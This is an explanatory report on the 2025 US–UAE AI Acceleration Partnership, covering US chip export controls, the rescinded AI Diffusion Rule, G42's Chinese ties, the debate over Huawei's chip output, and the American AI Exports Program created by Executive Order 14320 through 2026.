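# The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and the Trump administration's AI export strategy

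## The May 2025 agreement and the export rules before it

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership is a framework for cooperation on artificial intelligence that the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its main project is a data center campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is to build the campus, and American companies are to run data centers on it. In return, the UAE promised to protect American technology and invest in data centers in the United States. Two months later, the Trump administration made exporting complete American AI systems a general policy through its AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320.

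The two governments had to agree on this because sending the chips to Abu Dhabi required a license from the US government. That requirement was still in place the day after the announcement.

### How US chip controls reached the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, the act has Commerce keep a list of controlled items and lets it require a license before anyone exports them, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country. A license permits a particular export. The seller applies for it, and BIS approves or refuses.

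BIS decides which AI chips to control using a score called "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the strictest category covers any chip that scores at least 4,800, as well as any chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a "performance density" (its score divided by its area) of at least 5.92. The density test prevents designers from escaping the control just by making a modern chip smaller. Anyone building a large AI data center would want chips above these thresholds. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, and its successor, the B200, scores about 36,000.

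Nvidia has most of these chips made in Taiwan, but BIS can still restrict their export because it also claims authority over foreign-made chips whose manufacture depends on certain American software, technology or equipment.

The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, were aimed at China. A year later BIS extended them to other countries, including the UAE, out of concern that China might get chips through intermediaries, according to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg story by Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein. BIS sorts countries into Country Groups, which determine how freely controlled goods may go to each country, and the license requirement covered groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Cleary Gottlieb note. D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, but has never included the UAE. The UAE was in D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, according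 to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The chip controls therefore reached the UAE, a close American partner, through D:4, an older list that BIS keeps because of concerns about missile technology.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes in detail, extended the license requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier included the United States and 18 allies, whose companies could buy chips with few obstacles. The third covered China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and BIS would presume denial of their license applications. All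 other countries were in the second tier. *UAE chip deal*, Combs's article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, lists the UAE there along with Saudi Arabia, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and India.

BIS would presume approval for exports to a second-tier country until the country's total reached 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse exports past that total. The ceiling equals about 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 B200s. A government could get its ceiling raised to as much as double by giving Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips.

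Several kinds of purchase did not count toward the ceiling. An exception for small orders let a single buyer take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Two authorizations for vetted companies were more important. One was for firms with headquarters in the first tier, such as Microsoft, and the other was also open to second-tier firms, which would include G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that each company would have had its own allotment, separate from the country's. The companies had to meet requirements on ownership, cybersecurity and supply chains, and accept a ban on training the most advanced AI models outside the first tier without BIS permission.

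The rule would therefore have allowed a good deal of computing power into the UAE. But BIS would have set the quantities in advance by formula, and an Emirati company would have had to pass vetting to get its share. That vetting could also have depended on a government-to-government assurance. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to begin complying.

### G42 and its Chinese ties

G42 is a technology group closely tied to the Emirati state. Its owners include the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Its subsidiary Khazna runs data centers, and another, Core42, rents out computing. American officials and members of Congress had worried for years about the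 group's dealings with Chinese companies, above all Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips. During the Biden administration G42 agreed to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft in 2024. Microsoft also got a seat on G42's board, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials still doubted G42 would separate from China entirely, though the UAE repeatedly gave assurances that it would keep to the terms.

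### The announcements of May 13 and May 15

The bargaining began well before Trump's trip. Sheikh Tahnoon traveled to Washington in March 2025, in part to press for easier access to Nvidia chips, and during that visit the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, then spent several days in the UAE before Trump arrived. Sacks argued publicly that China was catching up and that the United States had to gather partners quickly.

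On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The Government Accountability Office found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was also a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule only on November 19, 2026, when it also restored the older license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

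Lawyers could argue over which text governed in the meantime, but it made little difference to the UAE in May 2025 because both required a license. The unenforced rule required one for the whole world, and the 2023 controls required one for country group D:4, which includes the UAE. The formula that set a fixed ceiling was no longer in force, so the number of chips for Abu Dhabi was open to negotiation.

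Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the campus's unveiling at the Qasr Al Watan palace on May 15. Combs's *UAE-US AI Campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at the signing ceremony.

### What the governments published

No full text of the agreement appears to be public. The closest public document is the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), a statement of four short paragraphs. In the statement, the United States agrees to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a first 1-gigawatt data center, on condition that the project meets American security standards. The two governments also agree to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days to implement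 these commitments. The statement includes no chip quantities or promise of licenses.

The US Department of Commerce's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes plans for a 10-square-mile campus that will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 will build and operate it "in partnership with several US companies". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a stronger American role, saying that American companies "will operate the data centers" and sell cloud services from them across the region. The location is part of the commercial case because nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for an AI service to respond quickly.

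Commerce also said the computing is for US hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large cloud data centers) and "approved cloud service providers". The release does not specify who approves providers or by what criteria, so it is unclear whether Core42, which is also a cloud provider, could qualify. An unnamed source told Combs that "approved UAE entities" would get the chips they needed. The two governments are also to strengthen Know Your Customer checks, in which a cloud company verifies who is renting its machines.

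The terms on investment and security come mainly from *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a White House fact sheet. In it, the UAE commits to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also commits to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States and to prevent diversion, the physical movement of chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them. Financing a share of someone else's project in Texas could count toward the investment commitment, and the fact sheet sets no deadline and gives no way to measure whether the American data centers match those in the UAE.

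Two weeks later the Emirati ambassador in Washington added some detail on security. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) described a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved Emirati organizations would submit to regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments.

### What is known only from the press

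None of these documents contains the figure most often attached to the deal, 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The figure dates to at least May 13, when Hawkins and colleagues attributed it to people familiar with the talks and credited the New York Times with some earlier details. They reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year to 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. On May 15, a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail cited two sources for nearly the same terms and added that the arrangement might run to 2030. Both reports described a draft that could still change, and one of the Reuters sources said that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day.

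The Reuters sources also described a stricter investment term, under which G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. Under the published wording, the duty falls on the UAE as a whole, which can pay instead of building. Either the negotiators softened the term or the sources were describing an earlier draft.

The draft gave a number of chips but did not specify the type, so it was unclear how much computing power it covered. A working group was to decide later what counted as an advanced chip and set the security requirements. By Bloomberg's figures, G42's share would be 300,000 chips over three years, yet Hawkins and colleagues put it at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. Each chip would have to equal three to five H100s, more than a B200 does on the BIS score, so their sources were probably assuming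 later chips or including years after 2027.

They also said that this was about four times what G42 could have bought under the Diffusion Rule. A quarter of their total is 250,000 to 375,000 H100s, at least five times the country ceiling of 50,000, so they seem to have assumed that G42 would have passed the vetting for its own company allotment. If it had failed, the new draft would have allowed far more than four times as much as the old rule.

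Some later accounts left out this uncertainty. On May 16 Patel and colleagues called the 500,000 chips a "guaranteed import quota", but neither government published anything that supports that description. The trade publication MEED was more careful, noting in *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* that the American statements did not even indicate which chips would go into the campus.

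### Stargate UAE and the size of the campus

The campus's first named project, Stargate UAE, was announced a week after the unveiling. It is a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI computers and the first foreign site of Stargate, the infrastructure program OpenAI had launched in the United States that January. G42 is to build the cluster, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, Cisco supplies the networking and security, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank is a partner, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI paired the cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites and said it expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. The announcements gave no date for the cluster's other 800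 megawatts or the campus's remaining 4 gigawatts.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million B200 chips, more than any other AI infrastructure project announced by then (quoted in Combs). That works out to 2 kilowatts per chip, about half for the chip and the rest for other processors, networking and cooling. The table uses the same figure for the smaller stages and for the ceiling the Diffusion Rule would have put on the UAE.

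| | Power | B200 chips at 2 kW each | Announced date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule country ceiling, 2025–2027 | about 44 MW | about 22,000 | – |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 MW | 100,000 | 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 500,000 | none |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 2.5 million | none |

These are upper estimates, because the chips in GB300 systems draw more power than a B200 and fewer of them would fit into the same number of megawatts. Even so, the first 200 megawatts would hold more than four times the country ceiling, and more than twice that ceiling after the largest increase the rule allowed. Under the Diffusion Rule, the project could have gone ahead only through the company authorizations, with their vetting and limits on training. A year of the reported imports, 500,000 chips, would fill 1 gigawatt.

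## The argument for selling American AI abroad, and the Huawei comparison

After the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule's formula, it needed another justification for selling the UAE chips on this scale. Sacks, the White House AI adviser, offered it most often. In a television interview the week after Trump's trip, he asked "who do we want these countries to partner with?", according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He argued that Gulf states that could not buy American AI would buy it from China, creating "a Huawei Belt and Road". The phrase refers to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China builds ports, railways and telecoms networks abroad.

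### The case officials made

Sacks judged the race with China by market share. He said at Davos in January 2026 that if the whole world used Chinese technology in five years, one could assume China had won, while worldwide use of American "chips and AI models" would suggest an American victory. His precedent was desktop computing in the 1990s, which Microsoft and Intel came to dominate through partnerships. "The companies able to build the biggest ecosystems are the ones that win," he told Combs (2026) in *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*. This is the usual reasoning about platforms, in which programmers write for the hardware that most customers own, each new program makes that hardware more attractive, and the revenue pays for the next generation of chips. A country whose engineers had learned Huawei's tools would be hard to win back.

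Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made a similar argument in February 2025, writing that the Diffusion Rule would help China spread its AI as it had spread its 5G equipment a decade earlier, Combs reported. Microsoft had a large stake in the outcome because it had invested in G42 and sold cloud services in the Gulf.

In May 2025 Senate Democrats wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had partnered with Huawei and held joint exercises with the Chinese military. The senators saw these ties as a reason for strict conditions, while Sacks saw them as a reason to sell before Huawei did.

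Lutnick proposed to limit the risk by having American companies operate the exported chips. On June 4, 2025, he told a Senate Appropriations subcommittee that allies could have advanced chips if approved American cloud and data center operators ran them, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025). He complained that the Diffusion Rule had put Poland in its strictest tier, though Poland was in the second. *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says* (Dress, 2025) called the testimony the administration's most detailed plan yet for new controls. In a July letter to Lutnick, the Republican representative Mark Alford (2025) praised the testimony and asked for "a stable exporting structure".

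Lutnick's condition fits the American companies on the Abu Dhabi campus better than it fits G42, which was to get a fifth of the chips under the reported draft. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said at Davos that the company's first licensed chips would serve customers such as Microsoft and OpenAI, but American customers are a weaker safeguard than an American operator.

Sacks relied more on the size of the equipment. In July 2025, he said critics talked as if chips were "like diamonds in a briefcase", when they were really mainframe computers (The National, 2025). That August, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that because the racks weigh tons, chip smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). But the weight of the racks does not stop a Chinese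 company from renting the chips over a network.

Sacks was also inconsistent about how serious the danger was. In Riyadh he said there was "not a risk" of losing the technology through "a friend like Saudi Arabia". In the television interview he called Chinese access "certainly a concern that we have to take seriously". Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy replied to the Riyadh remark that the technology could be transferred without the hosts intending it, because advanced AI in the Gulf would attract foreign spies.

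Some supporters thought the security terms would help sales. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argued that written standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised a monitoring system that G42 had volunteered to build so that American officials could check who was using its clusters. By March 2026, when Iran was attacking the UAE, Helberg was also giving a diplomatic reason for the partnership, saying the war made its work "even more meaningful" and praising the Emiratis' courage.

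The last argument was financial. Sacks wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI" and stressed the matching investment they had promised to make in the United States. At Davos he added that the campus could ease some of the pressure on American electricity supplies. This part of the case had support outside the Republican Party. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, said he did not know "how you win the AI race" without partners that had capital and energy. McGurk was by then an adviser to Cisco, one of the suppliers to Stargate UAE.

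### How many chips Huawei could make

If Huawei had no chips to sell, the UAE could not have turned to it after a US refusal, at least not soon. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, gave the administration's estimate to a House subcommittee on June 12, 2025. He said Huawei could make "at or below 200,000" of its Ascend AI chips that year and that "most or all" would go to companies in China. Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, compared this with the research firm Omdia's estimate that Nvidia shipped at least two million AI chips to its largest customers in 2024. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, told Kessler that the Huawei figure was surprisingly small.

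Kessler, the official with the lowest estimate of Huawei's output, warned the committee that China was investing heavily and "catching up quickly". He also supported the sale, saying the Gulf deals would "help cement America's primacy".

Other estimates for 2025 were higher. Public reporting cited in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 300,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 100,000 of the newer 910C, twice Kessler's maximum. A Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted that the 200,000 figure also left out Huawei's stockpile of 2.9 million 910B dies (the silicon inside the chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The stockpile is the best reason to doubt that Huawei was as short of chips as Kessler's number implies. But Huawei still had to turn the dies into working processors,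 and Chinese customers alone wanted more than a million processors that year.

The estimates for 2026 are much further apart. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that White House officials expected Huawei's output of 910Cs to rise to "a few million" in 2026. They had used that estimate in deciding to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, challenged the estimate in a letter to Lutnick that the committee published in 2025. He cited findings that the 910C's critical parts came from TSMC and two South Korean companies. Because TSMC's supply had been cut off, he doubted that China could make the chip at scale, "or even at all".

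David Feith, who held posts at the State Department and the National Security Council under Trump, gave senators a far lower figure in June 2026. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei's 2026 production would equal between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The institute put American production at 6.89 million on the same measure.

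These figures use different units but can be roughly converted. Moolenaar accepts in his letter that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, with 384 chips, beats an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300. A 910C therefore has about a fifth of a Blackwell chip's performance, or somewhat more. Two million 910Cs, a low reading of "a few million", would equal at least 375,000 Blackwells, more than twice the top of the think tank's range. Even in the same units, then, the White House and the Institute for Progress disagreed about how much Huawei could make. Feith's evidence on quality favors the lower estimate. He testified that Huawei's latest chip, on sale for three months, still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

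### What Huawei offered abroad

The first Huawei project Sacks seized on was in Malaysia. On May 19, 2025, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026 and have access to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here," Sacks wrote on X, adding that the administration was rescinding the Diffusion Rule "just in time". The next day, Teo's office withdrew the remarks without explanation, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia (Taipei Times, 2025). Developing Telecoms reported that the service at the launch ran on eight Huawei chips. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry later called the project a private one that the government had neither developed nor supported.

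In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered its older 910B chips, in the low thousands, to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei was also offering remote use of a CloudMatrix system in China, but was not ready to export the 910C because it had too few. Bloomberg's sources knew of no completed deals and said that Emirati organizations, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had shown no interest. Saudi Arabia seemed more open, and one source described talks with its data and AI authority as advanced.

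| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| UAE imports in the reported draft, per year | 500,000 |
| G42's share of those imports, per year | 100,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output, Kessler's estimate | at most 200,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output, from public reporting | about 400,000 |
| Huawei chips in the Malaysian plan | 3,000 |
| Huawei's offers in the Gulf and Thailand | low thousands |

It is fairer to compare Huawei's output with G42's share of the 500,000 chips than with the total, which critics usually use. The other four-fifths were for American companies, which were very unlikely to use Huawei processors in their Abu Dhabi data centers. Supplying G42's 100,000 chips a year would have taken half of Huawei's 2025 output, by Kessler's estimate, when Chinese demand was more than five times what Huawei could make. G42 would still have received less computing power, because Huawei's chips were at least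 a generation behind Nvidia's. None of the reported offers reached a tenth of G42's share.

A shortage of chips only partly explains the lack of sales. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export rules, because Huawei relies on American technology to produce them. The department removed the phrase "anywhere in the world" after Beijing objected, but still warned of penalties. Gulf buyers therefore had to consider how Washington would react as well as when Huawei could deliver.

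### Whether there was any hurry

American officials drew opposite conclusions from Huawei's small offers. According to Bloomberg's sources, those who favored the Gulf projects wanted to move quickly so that Huawei could not lock in customers now and send larger shipments later. Their opponents inside the administration thought an offer of a few thousand older chips showed that the United States could take its time, and they wanted to use Nvidia's dominance to get stronger security conditions.

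The newsletter ChinaTalk argued that China had an acute shortage of chips, so every chip Huawei sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer in China. On that view, a Huawei sale to Abu Dhabi would have taken some business from Nvidia but also slowed Chinese AI a little.

The supporters' reply depends on what Huawei may be able to do later, and it has some merit. Just Security doubted that China could soon offer a full alternative, but thought that small clusters running DeepSeek's models might begin to tie users to Chinese technology. That is a reason to get American systems into the Gulf early, but it does not explain why the UAE needed 500,000 chips a year or why Washington should have accepted weaker terms to get them there sooner.

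Slow licensing then partly tested the prediction. As of July 2026, fourteen months after the announcement, G42 had received only a "first batch" of American chips, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). No sale of Huawei AI chips to the UAE seems to have become public in that time. But the Emiratis still expected to get American chips, and might have acted differently if the US had refused outright.

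### Chips and computing that leave the United States

Another objection is that the chips were needed at home. In a February 2026 statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democrats asked why Trump wanted to send advanced chips to the UAE when American startups, universities and small businesses needed them. Ben Buchanan, who served in the Biden administration, had argued more broadly in spring 2025 that the United States and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in computing power, so "we should be careful where we send this".

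Others worried about where companies would train the most advanced models. An unnamed administration official said the G42 deal could put the most powerful training facility of 2029 in the UAE. In July 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to continue encouraging companies to keep most of their computing for frontier training in the United States.

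In May 2025 Moolenaar's committee called the Gulf chip deals a vulnerability for China to exploit. By June 27 he was praising the UAE agreement, but he asked Lutnick for conditions, including numerical limits, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). He proposed that no American hyperscaler keep more than 49% of its advanced computing overseas, and that no country without a US defense treaty host more than 10% of the world's computing for frontier training. He also wanted all frontier training to take place in the United States, which would make the 10% limit largely redundant. He asked Lutnick to cap computing power instead of the number of chips, because 500,000 chips a year will amount to far more computing as chips improve.

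Sacks replied by pointing to the matching investment. Whether that answers the objection depends on whether electricity or chip production is the bottleneck. If American companies have chips but lack the electricity to run them, a site in Abu Dhabi adds computing capacity that would not otherwise exist. If chip production is the bottleneck, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that another buyer does not get, even with the matching investment.

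The electricity argument is also about how quickly data centers can be connected, and the UAE was only slightly faster. According to Just Security, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months on average in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with two years in the United States. With a six-month wartime delay, 10% higher construction costs and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. Iran has already struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Sacks saw the attacks as support for his position, saying in March 2026 that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centers if they served China. That may be true, but companies deciding where to put their servers still have to consider the risk of attack.

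Exports may also weaken the political pressure to build at home. In 2025 Just Security warned that companies able to build in the Gulf would push less hard for faster permits and more power in the United States. It suggested making further exports conditional on equal progress at home.

### American chips with Chinese models

Sacks's test at Davos covered both chips and models. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly, quoted in The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*, also promised that the world would build its AI with American chips and use American models. Selling chips does not ensure that buyers use American models, because Nvidia servers can also run Chinese ones. China's DeepSeek was training its models on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Moolenaar cited in December 2025.

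ChinaTalk accused some supporters of exports of caring about "our market share of AI chips, not who uses them". Feith told senators that maximizing chip sales to China could help Chinese companies compete in cloud services, models and applications, which are also part of the American stack.

The administration's best answer is Lutnick's condition, because an American company that runs a data center will mostly want to sell American services from it. OpenAI, for example, is to help operate Stargate UAE and has its own models to sell. The argument is weaker for chips that G42 controls. The US Department of Commerce release on the campus contains no requirement that customers use American models.

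### Who depends on whom

The officials who wanted to take their time assumed that the UAE needed American chips more than the United States needed an Emirati customer, but that could change. Just Security pointed out in 2025 that Washington could withhold licenses if the Gulf states broke the terms, but that they could respond by freezing their payments, returning to Chinese suppliers or even trying to seize the chips. Moolenaar supported the deal but had a similar worry that partners could become "independent centers of frontier AI development that could constrain American options".

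The UAE will still want each new generation of chips, so a supplier willing to refuse sales keeps some leverage. In July 2026 BIS gave up much of that leverage by letting G42 and other named buyers receive advanced chips without a license. Just Security concluded that the administration had handed away "control over compute" and that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. Washington could tighten the rule again, but by then many more chips would be in Abu Dhabi.

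Ambassador Al Otaiba denies that the UAE is playing suppliers against each other. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," he said in a statement on the UAE Embassy website. Yet the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data center project with the French AI developer Mistral. Just Security read this as a sign of interest in options outside both the American and Chinese systems, though investing in a French project is very different from ordering Huawei chips.

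## The AI Action Plan, Executive Order 14320 and the export program, 2025–2026

On July 23, 2025, ten weeks after Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the administration applied its argument for the Gulf deals to the rest of the world. The White House published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommendations to federal agencies, and Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which turned one of those recommendations into a Commerce Department program.

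### Selling to allies and tightening controls

The export section of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is short and close to what Sacks had been saying since May. It recommends selling complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance". The plan describes failing to meet these countries' demand as "an unforced error", because the buyers would turn to America's rivals. The Commerce Department was to collect proposals for complete packages from groups of companies. Other agencies would then help close deals that met US-approved security requirements.

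The plan does not define the alliance. Its only stated condition for joining is that a country be willing, whereas the Diffusion Rule had sorted countries into tiers.

The same part of the plan recommends stricter controls. Commerce and other agencies were to explore using location verification features on advanced chips to make sure the chips were not in "countries of concern". Commerce was also to work with the intelligence agencies to learn where chips were being diverted, and to check on more buyers in countries where diversion was a high risk, especially those where BIS has no officer. The plan also recommends controlling the components of chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies mostly restricted only the complete machines. If allies sold China what American companies could not, Washington could respond with tariffs or by claiming authority over foreign goods made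 with American technology.

These two sets of recommendations support each other. More exports create more opportunities for diversion, so an administration that wants to sell widely needs better enforcement. Controls on chipmaking equipment also limit how many chips Huawei can make, which leaves other countries with fewer alternatives to Nvidia. But the administration moved faster on exports. It issued an executive order for the export program on the day the plan came out, while the plan recommended only that agencies "explore" location verification. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it over a network, a gap that BIS didn't move to close until November 2026.

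### What the executive order set up

The stated aims of the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), are to get other countries to adopt American AI, standards and governance models, and to make them less dependent on AI from US adversaries. Trump gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until October 21, 2025, to establish the American AI Exports Program in consultation with the State Department and the White House science office. Commerce then had to invite proposals from "industry-led consortia", groups of companies that could together supply a whole AI system.

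Every proposal had to cover five layers:

- hardware, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services, with an account of how much of it comes from American factories
- systems for moving and labeling data
- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming

A consortium also had to name its target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wanted. Its proposal had to comply with American export controls. The order changed no chip rules, so a company that needed a BIS license before July 23 still needed one afterwards.

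The commerce secretary selects the winning proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the science office. The winners become "priority AI export packages" and get priority access to federal support. The Export-Import Bank can offer loans and loan guarantees. The US International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project, guarantee its credit or insure it against political risks such as war and expropriation. The US Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies and technical assistance. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates this support and must also identify foreign regulations that hold back American sales. The order provided no new money and made all of this "subject to the availability of appropriations".

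### From public comments to a call for proposals

Commerce requested public comments in late 2025. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025) asked the department to make clear that the program would help companies export and would not "gatekeep" their sales. Omaar worried that a list of approved packages could make every other American AI export look unapproved.

The think tank CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) gave a good reason for selling complete systems. Alibaba and Huawei were already marketing "AI in a box", which they said combined Huawei chips, Alibaba cloud services and trained models. A ministry with few engineers may prefer a system that works on delivery to one it has to assemble from several American suppliers' products.

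The Commerce Department issued the call for proposals on March 16, 2026, almost eight months after the order, in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies could apply from April 1 to June 30.

The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, set out the detailed rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). It began with "pre-set" consortia, standing teams whose packages American officials can present to any foreign buyer. These teams did not need a customer yet. Each had to include an "anchor member", an American company with no foreign parent, and the largest supplier of each layer. Foreign companies could join unless they were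 from a country of concern such as China.

Commerce also wanted at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from US manufacturing. That could be difficult for a package built around Nvidia's chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan. But a proposal that falls below 51% is "not automatically disqualified", so the department can still accept it.

The rules on models were stricter. The model's owner had to be at least 51% American, with an exception for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A consortium could use a foreign open-weight model if an American company deployed and supported it, but Commerce would not accept one from a Chinese developer. This ban applied only to what the consortium offered. A buyer could take some layers and decline others, so it could still run a Chinese model on the American servers.

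A foreign "National Champion Enterprise" could supply most of the hardware or the AI model in a package for its own country if the commerce secretary found this to be in the U.S. national interest. This could appeal to governments that want American technology but with a domestic company in charge of part of it. G42 could in principle play this role in a package for the UAE, with an American company as anchor.

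### The first 33 packages and a new name

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced on July 6 that companies had submitted 78 applications to the AI export program. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department were short of staff for the work.

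Commerce had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days. On that timetable, even a company that applied on the last day would have had an answer by about September 19. The first 33 designations came two months later, on November 16. Understaffing may explain the delay, but some applications may have needed more work before Commerce judged them complete and the 60 days began.

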